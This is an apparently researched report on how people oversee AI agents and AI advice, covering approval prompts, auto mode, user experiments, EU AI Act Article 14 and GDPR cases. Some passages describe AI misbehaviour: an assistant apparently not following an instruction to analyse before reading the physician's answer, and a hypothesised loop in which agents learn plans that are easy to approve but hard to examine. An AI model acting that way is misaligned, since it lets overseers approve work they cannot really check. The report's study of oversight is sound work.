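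How much more often experienced users intervene is debatable. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises the same study as showing that they don't intervene much more often. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

Interruptions may also be replacing refusals. In Manual mode, a user can stop the agent by refusing its next request. With the prompts turned off, they have to interrupt it, so they will interrupt more often even if they supervise no more closely. A refusal prevents the action from starting, but an interruption can come too late, as Yue's did.

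The rise in automatic approval doesn't necessarily mean that trust grew with use. Anthropic notes that the agent required manual approval by default at the time, so some people may have wanted it to act more independently from the start but taken a while to change the settings. People who disliked the agent may also have left before their 750th session. The study did not measure how much control people felt they had, so it can't show whether that feeling influenced their choice.

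### Feeling in control while approving too much

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) directly measured how much control participants felt they had. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, calendar changes and an airport trip. Of the 18 actions the agent proposed, 11 were necessary for the user's request and 7 went beyond it, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

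One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the actions that a language model had not approved automatically. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Who decided | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
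|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, every time | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| A model first, then the participant | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| The participant's own rules | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved most of what the agent asked for. Their difference from the group that approved every action is statistically reliable, but their difference from the group with the model is less certain. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later and did not assign them randomly, but the result was similar without them.

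Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, and those who wrote their own rules did not feel reliably more or less in control than the others. How much control people felt therefore did not reflect how well they protected themselves from unrequested actions. Similarly, in the experiment on business travel requests, asking for confirmation did not detectably increase people's feeling of autonomy.

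Participants' high felt control was accurate in one sense, because refusing a prompt always stopped the action, though they lacked effective oversight. A control gap would arise if they also believed that their presence would prevent unwanted actions, but Yan did not ask about this.

Some approvals may not have been mistakes. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many people would welcome. Other approvals are harder to defend. The agent asked rule-writers 56 times to approve an unrequested action that they themselves had earlier said it should never take, and they approved it 24 times. They might have changed their minds once they saw the action in context, but they had nothing real to lose and little reason to think hard about it.

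In the group that had the model, it flagged all seven unrequested actions, but each flag led only to another prompt, and people approved 46% of the actions. Blocking every flagged action would have stopped all seven, but also three of the eleven actions the user needed. Claude Code's auto mode accepts this kind of tradeoff by blocking first and letting the agent look for another way. The prompts in Yan's experiment described each action neutrally, and people might have refused more often if the prompts had explained why the model had flagged the action.

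### Automatic approval outside coding

On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on individual and team plans. Many people who use these apps don't write code. Since September, Anthropic has been making agent tasks available from any Claude conversation, and its *Release notes* (2026) also describe a connection to Microsoft 365 that can send email if an organisation's administrators allow it.

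The published evidence for auto mode comes from coding, where software can often restore an earlier version of a file. An email can't be taken back once someone has read it. Several customers Vorwerck describes make an exception for messages, for this or a similar reason. An engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages on its own. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses it for all his coding but goes back to approving actions when Claude comments on a colleague's work. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the feature, so they are not typical users, but their caution matches that of the students who regretted letting OpenClaw send an email.

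Other companies' agents present a similar choice. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026 and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automated reviewers that offered little transparency or control. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission setting, while its agent mode did not let users set permissions for the remote browser it operated.

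For the traveller going to Lisbon, an automated check could be better than a final prompt in one respect. It would compare the purchase with the whole conversation, including the requirement that the ticket be refundable, which the traveller had forgotten by the tenth message. But if the check in Claude's apps works like the one in Claude Code, it doesn't read the contents of web pages, so it couldn't detect that the ticket was non-refundable if the fare conditions appeared only on the airline's site.

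## Programmers and physicians checking flawed AI work

People who let an agent act without asking can still check its work afterwards, but this protects them only if they find its mistakes, including the ones that look like good work. Two experiments from autumn 2026 tested whether people with relevant training can do this. In one, programmers supervised a coding agent, and in the other, physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI that kept getting worse. The experiments show how well people's confidence matches the quality of their checking, which bears on whether felt control exceeds actual control. They provide little evidence about why people delegate, because participants could not choose whether to have the AI's help.

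### Staying busy without evaluating

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular AI users about times they had accepted AI output without checking it carefully. Many had stayed active throughout. One said even a long exchange could be mindless if the follow-ups were mostly "yes", "no" or a request to fix whatever had not worked. Another would ask an agent to build something, look at a few functions and carry on without reading the code.

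A user can write "this did not work, fix this" without knowing why something failed, and the message doesn't help with faults the user hasn't seen. A record of these conversations would still show a person prompting, correcting and approving. If every message adds to a feeling of control, messages like this could add to it without improving oversight.

Some interviewees knew they were checking less. One called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Another described staying in control while deliberately paying less attention to unimportant tasks, and sometimes scrolled through YouTube while Codex worked. Others realised only later that they had stopped checking, for instance when an AI cited an article that did not exist.

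### Perceived, behavioural and effective oversight

For their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues distinguished between three kinds of oversight:

| Oversight | Meaning | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived | How carefully and successfully people think they checked | Ratings of confidence and thoroughness, from 1 to 5 |
| Behavioural | What people visibly did to check | Reading code, rereading the requirements, running tests, questioning the agent |
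| Effective | Whether people dealt with the fault | Fixed or not fixed |

The traveller to Lisbon had the first two but not the third.

Perceived oversight is a person's belief about how well they have checked the AI's work, so it is not quite the same as felt control. The two are similar when the person's main role is to catch errors, because a supervisor cannot influence an error they miss.

The 36 participants all knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short programming tasks in two rounds of three. The agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, edit it, run it or ask the agent about it. In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one with a hidden defect that passed a set of automatic tests, and one that visibly failed the tests and included a comment explaining the problem. The researchers had warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functions.

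In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. A participant could expose this by entering a $50 charge and a $50 refund, which should give a total of zero.

### Confident either way

Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%), but the rate varied widely by defect. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund defect, while only one of 12 fixed a program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes. The overall rate therefore depends as much on the defects the researchers chose as on the programmers.

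Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place (79%), they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. After the researchers showed participants their results, average confidence on hidden-defect tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09.

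This looks like a positive control gap, because people thought they had made sure the program worked. But they may have been confident in the agent rather than in their own checking, and the question didn't separate the two.

People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they did not. Sixteen people fixed one hidden defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. However, people gave these ratings after finishing the task, so finding a defect may have convinced them that they had been thorough. The ratings were also of little use for comparing people, because those who generally rated themselves higher did not check more.

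People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they did not, although some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Counting a user's messages and clicks may therefore be a poor way to measure oversight.

The researchers also recorded gaze with smart glasses, and heart and breathing measures with a watch. Across all hidden-defect tasks, people's eyes settled on fewer points per minute when they fixed the defect than when they didn't, but this pattern reversed when the researchers compared each person's successes with their own failures. The heart and breathing measures did not distinguish success from failure either, so software could not yet use these signals to tell when a user has stopped checking properly.

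Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Less skilled programmers were not correspondingly less confident, so they probably most overestimated how well they were checking the AI's work.

### How the hidden defects got through

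Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did in each of the 71 tasks:

| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic tests alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Generic checks were by far the most common reason for failure. Participants reran the example they had been working with, or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. One participant reported running the available tests and said, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

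Other participants thought about what could go wrong but tested the wrong thing. In the refund task, testing a cancelled charge would have been sensible, but the program handled cancelled charges correctly. In five tasks, people ran a test that exposed the defect, looked at the result and didn't notice that it was wrong.

The programmers did more than the required tests in 65 of the 71 tasks. Behavioural oversight was therefore almost universal, but it was often ineffective because their checks did not expose the fault. The testers who approved dangerous commands had a different problem, since many of them may not have read the prompt at all.

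In the second round, participants fixed 51% of the hidden defects, up from 28% in the first. They were no more likely to make extra checks (91% compared with 92%), but they recognised defects more often. Practice may explain this, or they may have learned from their first-round results that a program could pass the tests and still be wrong.

### An AI that gradually fails

A hospital's AI may work well for months and then start to fail. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated this in a randomised experiment with 48 participants. The researchers describe all the participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with help from an AI they understood to be 96% accurate.

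Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. The accuracy of these unaided first answers did not change significantly during the experiment.

| Recordings | AI's accuracy | Participants' accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 90% | 81% |
| 11–20 | 60% | Above the AI's, below unaided accuracy |
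| 21–30 | 50% | Above the AI's, below unaided accuracy |
| 31–40 | 0% | 58%, also below unaided accuracy |

For the last ten recordings, the AI always gave the wrong one of two possible answers, so participants made mistakes only when they agreed with it, which they did 42% of the time. Anyone who realised the AI was always wrong could have scored 100% by giving the opposite answer.

Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. Either the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or they should do no worse than the person alone. When the AI was at its best, participants working with it did no better than the AI alone. Once it got worse, they did better than the AI alone but worse than people working without it.

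Afterwards, only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 37.5% said they had noticed.

In the last ten trials, the sound and its accompanying pictures came from different recordings, which was another warning. The researchers can't say how much of the final drop in accuracy came from this mismatch and how much from the AI's wrong answers. But the people who answered first faced the same mismatch, and their unaided accuracy held up, which suggests that the AI's answers caused most of the drop.

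Unlike the programmers, the physicians became less sure of themselves. They lost confidence in their unaided answers, although those answers were as accurate as before, and this confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians believed the 96% figure and so questioned their own judgment when they disagreed with the AI. The study did not measure felt control, but it shows that people can over-rely on an AI while losing confidence in themselves, so over-reliance evidently does not require an inflated feeling of control.

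Physicians' experience did not affect the results. However, the review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists, in which experience reduced the effect of wrong AI suggestions but did not eliminate it. When the AI's suggestion about a mammogram was wrong, the share that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

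### Does judging first help?

On the last ten recordings, physicians who answered before seeing the AI's answer scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The opposite was expected, because physicians who answered first would already have a judgment to compare with the AI's. With only 24 people in each group, the gap could be due to chance, but there was no sign of the expected benefit.

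This was surprising because an earlier experiment had found that forcing people to reflect does reduce over-reliance. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. An AI that was right 75% of the time suggested what to replace. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

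When the AI was wrong, people who were shown its suggestion right away picked the wrong ingredient it suggested 64% of the time and the right one 8% of the time. With the three forcing designs, people picked the AI's wrong ingredient 48% of the time and the right one 27% of the time. People with no AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time, so the forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost when people saw the wrong suggestion right away. Across all the meals, including those the AI got right, people were no more accurate with the forcing designs than with the plain explanations.

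Buçinca and colleagues also found no significant difference between the three designs, so their study supports forcing reflection in general more strongly than it supports judging first. People gave the most effective designs the least favourable ratings, so it would not be easy to persuade them to use those designs.

The results may differ partly because people sometimes abandon a correct first judgment after seeing the AI's answer. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) measured accuracy before and after people saw wrong advice. In their first experiment, 150 people read witness testimony and rated the probability that a defendant was guilty as high, medium or low. Among those who judged first, 66% were right before they saw the AI's wrong assessment and 43% afterwards. Among those who saw the AI's assessment first and then confirmed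 or changed it, 34% were right. The difference between 43% and 34% was not statistically significant.

Only 25 of the 150 accepted the AI's wrong assessment outright. Most of the others who gave a wrong final answer chose "medium", so the AI seems to have made them doubt their judgment without fully persuading them.

People may be more likely to stand by a first judgment if they can see why the AI is wrong. In the meal experiment, the AI overlooked an ingredient that was visible on the plate. The physicians had no such obvious proof when they listened to a heart sound, and they had good reason to think that the AI was better at the task than they were. No study has tested this explanation by requiring people to judge first and varying how obvious the AI's mistakes are.

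The effect of forcing people to reflect may also depend on personality. Buçinca and colleagues found that it helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three ways of forcing reflection did not reduce the AI's influence, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

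Having users judge first creates another problem in chat, because the AI can read their judgment before forming its own. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American physicians a chat assistant for difficult diagnoses. Physicians who saw its opinion first scored 85% and those who gave their own first scored 82%, not a significant difference. The assistant was usually right, so the trial provides little evidence about how well physicians catch its errors. But the researchers had instructed it to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, and the transcripts suggested that it did not always do so. A physician who types an opinion before asking for the AI's may therefore have their own repeated back to them. Software could prevent this by withholding the physician's answer until the model has finished its analysis.

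*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of making people reflect on an AI's plan. In the study, 214 people reviewed plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some first answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither. People who examined the assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, but the difference was significant only when compared with the "what if" group, not with people who answered no questions. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, even though that group accepted the most flawed drafts.

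A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants, ranks the four groups' accuracy in the reverse order from the first, with the assumptions group last. It also reverses the finding that people judged flawless drafts more accurately than flawed ones. This could mean the researchers accidentally coded right answers as wrong in the second analysis. If so, questions about assumptions may help more than the first analysis suggests, but the published results are not enough to tell.

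Even when a design reliably makes people think, they may not know where to look. Such a design might have helped in the six programming tasks where participants relied on the automatic tests alone. But in 28 of the 37 other tasks where they left the defect in place, they had already put extra effort into checks that did not reveal it.

### Making mistakes easier to see

When a failure is obvious, people know where to look. Participants in the programming experiment readily identified the visible failures. This was a weak test of vigilance, though, because they could not submit a program until it passed the automatic tests.

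Seeing a failure may also make people more careful for a short time, though a single success may be enough to end the effect. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. However, the second figure comes from six people, and participants fixed hidden defects at about the same rate before any visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

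A warning also has to be easy to interpret. The comment on a failed program told participants what was wrong with it, whereas the physicians had to notice that the sound and pictures didn't match and work out that the system was malfunctioning. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that AI systems should display their uncertainty, and that hospitals and developers should monitor the systems for unusual patterns across many patients, which a physician under time pressure would struggle to spot.

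Explanations can help if they make checking easy. In the loan experiment, people who saw explanations gave up more correct answers, but those explanations offered no quick way to tell whether the AI was right. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the answer.

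They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was usually right. Highlighting the AI's route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes but made no clear difference in smaller ones, which people could more easily solve themselves. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help, because they were hard to follow through the maze.

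When the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall. In one version, the route changed colour where it crossed the wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version. Over-reliance also fell when people earned 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent. People may therefore check more carefully when a decision matters to them, as several of the programmers said they would.

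The maze explanations worked partly because the researchers made sure every wrong answer came with a visible error. A language model can give a fluent, plausible explanation for a wrong answer, and checking that explanation may take as long as doing the task.

For some decisions, software could help people check an AI's work by showing their request beside the relevant facts. Before the Lisbon traveller paid, the booking software could display the request for a refundable ticket beside the fare conditions, taken directly from the airline. The traveller would see "refundable" next to "non-refundable" without having to remember the fourth message or search the airline's site.

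## Human oversight in European law and in companies' claims

Companies that make booking software can choose whether to show "refundable" next to "non-refundable". For some more consequential decisions, such as lending and hiring, European law will require companies to make effective oversight possible. An older privacy rule already restricts decisions in which no person has a real say. Both rules concern actual control, not the feeling of it, and neither is evidence of why people delegate. Lawmakers and companies often treat a person's presence as proof of control, but the experiments on permission prompts and flawed code give good reason to doubt that it is.

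### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight and applies only to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that an outside body must assess, such as certain medical devices. Others are high-risk because of what they are used for. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice. The list includes credit scoring, so a bank's loan system would count, but it doesn't include booking a trip to a wedding.

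The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

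The article then lists what the system must enable an overseer to do:

| Point | Ability | Example for a bank's loan system |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's limits and monitor it for anomalies | A loan officer knows it is unreliable for self-employed applicants and can see when refusals suddenly rise |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Training covers how often officers accept wrong scores |
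| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | The officer knows what a score of 80 means |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The officer can approve an applicant it rejected |
| (e) | Intervene or stop it safely | The officer can halt automatic refusals without losing applications |

When remote biometric identification produces a match, such as between a face in a crowd and a watchlist, two competent people must separately confirm it before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

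A loan officer could have all five abilities and still approve nearly every wrong recommendation. Point (b) is especially weak because people can know about a risk and still miss it, like the programmers who overlooked hidden defects after reading a warning that the automatic tests were incomplete. The word "effectively" could support a stricter reading, in which the provider must show that overseers actually catch errors, but courts have not yet had to decide this.

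Point (e) calls for a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. A typed message that waits in a queue until the agent has finished, as Yue's may have done, would hardly qualify.

### Providers, deployers and private users

The provider must make oversight possible. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and tell people when it helps make decisions about them.

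Authority and support matter because an officer who needs a manager's permission to overrule a score has little control over the loan. But the article does not limit how many cases an officer can be required to review in an hour, and it lets deployers organise their own staff. A bank could therefore buy a system with a good override button and give its officers no time to use it.

The traveller to Lisbon would have neither set of duties, because the Act does not treat people who use AI for personal purposes as deployers. It also does not require anyone to oversee the booking on the traveller's behalf.

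Chat assistants are harder to classify because people use them for almost anything. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an assistant would count as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's advertising promotes, say, screening job applicants. The guidelines are not binding, and according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the Commission was taking comments on them until July 23.

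Arthur Cox explains that linked agents count as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. A company could not escape the rules by splitting a hiring decision among several agents. The draft says a company also could not take a system outside the rules "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement" (quoted in Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high risk AI system*, 2026). But the kind of human involvement may help a provider show that its system does only a narrow or preparatory task, which can exempt the system.

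### When the duty begins

Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed it because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. The start date moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for products. The regulation did not change the article's wording.

Older systems may be exempt from the duty for longer. If a company first sells a loan-scoring system in November 2027, Article 14 will not apply to that system, or to copies sold later, unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. The regulation also lets the Commission limit Article 14 for products whose own safety laws give equivalent protection.

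The same regulation softened a duty that covers all AI systems used at work. Employers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. People who oversee high-risk systems will still need the competence and training that Article 26 requires.

The Commission still has to issue guidelines on how to comply with Articles 14 and 26. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has already published its *Human oversight guideline*, and DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists an international draft standard on the subject.

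A draft European standard may matter more, because companies that follow an officially recognised standard are legally presumed to comply. DIN, the German standards institute, published the draft as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until October 7, 2026. Its headings cover how quickly an overseer must react, what to do when no person could intervene in time, and how to handle overload. Another heading is "Testing for automation bias", and testing for this bias is more demanding than asking overseers to stay aware of it.

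### Decisions that a person only appears to make

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has restricted automated decisions since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way, such as the refusal of an online loan application. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. If a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

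The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a reviewer who changes nothing. A bank could pay someone to click "confirm" on every automated refusal, then say that a human had decided. European data protection authorities rejected this in guidelines from 2018. In their view, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and the review must be more than a token one.

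The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a related problem in December 2023. A lender had refused an applicant a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

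Without this ruling, the applicant might have had nobody to hold to account. SCHUFA could have said that it made no decision, and the lender could have said that a person made it, though the lender knew little about how SCHUFA reached the score.

The Court did not say how often a lender must follow a score before it "draws strongly" on it. One way to estimate this is to use the difference that psychologists used for the button and the light. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of 100 applicants with low scores and 12 of 100 similar applicants with high scores. The score then changes the chance of refusal by 85 percentage points, which leaves the loan officer little influence. The officer's signature would therefore be weak evidence of who made the decision. The officer may still have been careful, since the score might predict repayment very well.

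### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, doubts that such rules work even when officials take them seriously. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies. Some prohibit fully automated decisions, some protect officials' discretion to overrule an algorithm, and others require their involvement to be "meaningful".

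Green argues that all of these oversight policies depend on people being able to spot an algorithm's mistakes, and that research shows they mostly can't. People defer to bad advice, and when they overrule an algorithm, they often make the decision worse. He thinks the policies are harmful as well as ineffective, because an agency can answer complaints about a flawed algorithm by pointing out that an official has the final word. This makes the algorithm look safe and draws attention away from whether the agency should use it at all.

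Experiments with AI largely support his claim about people's abilities, although people did much better when errors were easy to see. It is harder to test whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems, because a researcher would have to show that agencies adopt algorithms they would have rejected if there were no human reviewer.

This second criticism applies less to the AI Act than to a rule that relies on oversight alone, because the Act also sets requirements for data, accuracy and risk management, and directs oversight particularly at the risks that remain. Still, a forum post, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, makes much the same complaint about Article 14, that nobody has evidence this kind of oversight works.

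Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works, then submit both to public review before they adopt the algorithm. The burden of proof would fall on the agency instead of on the official who has to catch the errors. He does not propose removing people from decisions.

### Blaming the nearest person

An overseer with too little control to prevent a failure may still take the blame for it, which protects the technology and the company behind it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, names this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

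Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts of both emphasised the operators' errors, although the automated systems had given them confusing information at the critical moment. The Air France pilots had also had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, which is consistent with Bainbridge's account of fading skills.

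A pedestrian's death in Arizona in 2018 partly fits the pattern. One of Uber's self-driving test cars hit her while its safety operator was looking at a phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The operator was inattentive, but decades of research on monitoring automation had led people to expect that kind of lapse.

Elish's argument is about how much control other people think the operator had. An approval button makes its user look responsible for whatever follows, even if the prompt gave too little information to judge the action. People may feel less responsible when they can only approve an AI's single proposal, but that feeling won't protect them from an employer or a court that sees their name on the approval.

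### Testing whether oversight works

One answer to Green is to measure oversight before relying on it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests for Article 14 ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that a loan system has an override button and that its officers have been trained, but only an experiment can show whether the officers overrule the system when it is wrong.

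If a bank secretly inserts 20 wrong recommendations into an officer's work and the officer catches 8 (40%), the officer's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. If the bank tests its whole team with 200 wrong recommendations and they catch 80, the range for the team narrows to about 33% to 47%. The larger test costs far more, which helps explain why companies might prefer a checklist.

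Mitchell and colleagues call such planted errors "canaries". Anthropic's swapped permission prompt worked in much the same way. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that employers respond to missed canaries with a break, a change of task or retraining. They acknowledge that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can lose its value once it becomes a target. Officers who know that the bank plants errors might also learn to recognise the planted ones.

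### Better timing and better design

Another answer is to ask for people's judgment less often and at better moments. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that a check should come before an action that is hard to reverse, and that one which appears after a payment "records consent too late". They examined 63 public papers, manuals and other documents about agents to see which safeguards they described clearly:

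| Feature | Documents describing it clearly |
|---|---|
| How the agent uses tools | 40 |
| Records of what it did | 37 |
| Where a person or rule can stop it | 6 |
| Independent checking of its work | 4 |
| Recovery from a wrong action | 2 |
| A way to challenge an action | 1 |

An outsider reading the documents could usually find out what an agent can do but rarely how anyone would stop it. A detailed record of the Lisbon purchase would help the traveller prove what had happened, but it wouldn't help them get a refund. Companies may have safeguards that they don't describe, however, and the researchers chose the documents for their detail rather than at random.

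Mitchell and colleagues put more weight on design and working conditions. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who rely on AI lose the attention and skills they need to check it. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers train an agent on users' approvals, tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, and the agent learns to produce plans that are easy to approve but hard to examine.

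They recommend that agents stop for explicit verification before consequential steps, and that users record their own view before seeing the agent's. Employers should rotate overseers, give them regular practice without AI, stop rewarding them for speed, and avoid choosing anyone who benefits when the AI's work is approved. A private user can't meet that last condition, since the traveller who checks the itinerary also wants the booking finished.

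These proposals are untested, and the evidence for them is uneven. For example, physicians who judged heart sounds before seeing the AI's answer did no better than the others. Some of the evidence for lasting damage to people's skills comes from self-reports and early studies.

Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They say a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise while the task is running. Others expect better-aligned AI to make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this would require advances nobody has yet demonstrated. They add that training on users' preferences is a poor substitute because people often prefer fluent, agreeable answers that make them less sceptical.

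### "You're always in control"

Companies make claims about oversight too, often in advertising. Five questions help to assess a claim that a human stays in control:

1. What does the person see?
2. When do they see it?
3. What power do they have to stop the action?
4. How often do they catch errors?
5. Who measured this?

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it told users "you're always in control". The agent could browse websites, fill in forms and make purchases. Users could watch its browser and read a running description of its work, but following all of it would have removed much of the reason for using an agent.

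OpenAI said the agent would request permission before "actions of consequence", which is the right time to ask. But the company had trained the model to recognise those actions itself, so if it missed one, the user might learn of it only afterwards. The user also had to watch the agent during some sensitive tasks, such as sending email.

Users could interrupt the agent, take over its browser or stop the task at any point. These controls are real, but they help only if the user notices a problem in time. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) warns against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

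The announcement gave no figure for how often users caught errors. In OpenAI's tests, Operator, the agent's predecessor, asked for confirmation before 92% of risky actions, but that figure doesn't show how often users answered correctly. If users refused 60% of the unwanted actions they were asked about, like the people in Yan's experiment who reviewed every action, confirmation requests would stop about 55% of unwanted actions (0.92 × 0.60). If users did only as well as Anthropic's testers (13.6%), the requests would stop about 13%. Both results are far below "always", though neither is an estimate for ChatGPT agent.

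OpenAI also did the measuring itself, as Anthropic did for Claude Code.

### When companies overstate human review

Authorities can't yet penalise a company for breaching Article 14. Once they can, fines for a large company may reach €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. So far, the clearest ruling against an exaggerated claim of human review came in a case that workers brought under the GDPR.

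Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers after its software flagged them for possible fraud. The company said its employees had reviewed the cases. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that this review was much more than symbolic, and it treated the decisions as automated. Uber had to give the drivers information about how it made the decisions. A Dutch court later ordered the company to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply fully.

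In 2025, American authorities charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud for the opposite deception, telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases when workers in the Philippines were making them by hand.

A dispute over health insurance bears more directly on nominal review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had used software to reject more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Patients sued, arguing that no doctor had really reviewed their claims. Cigna disputed the report and said the software helped it pay for routine procedures faster.
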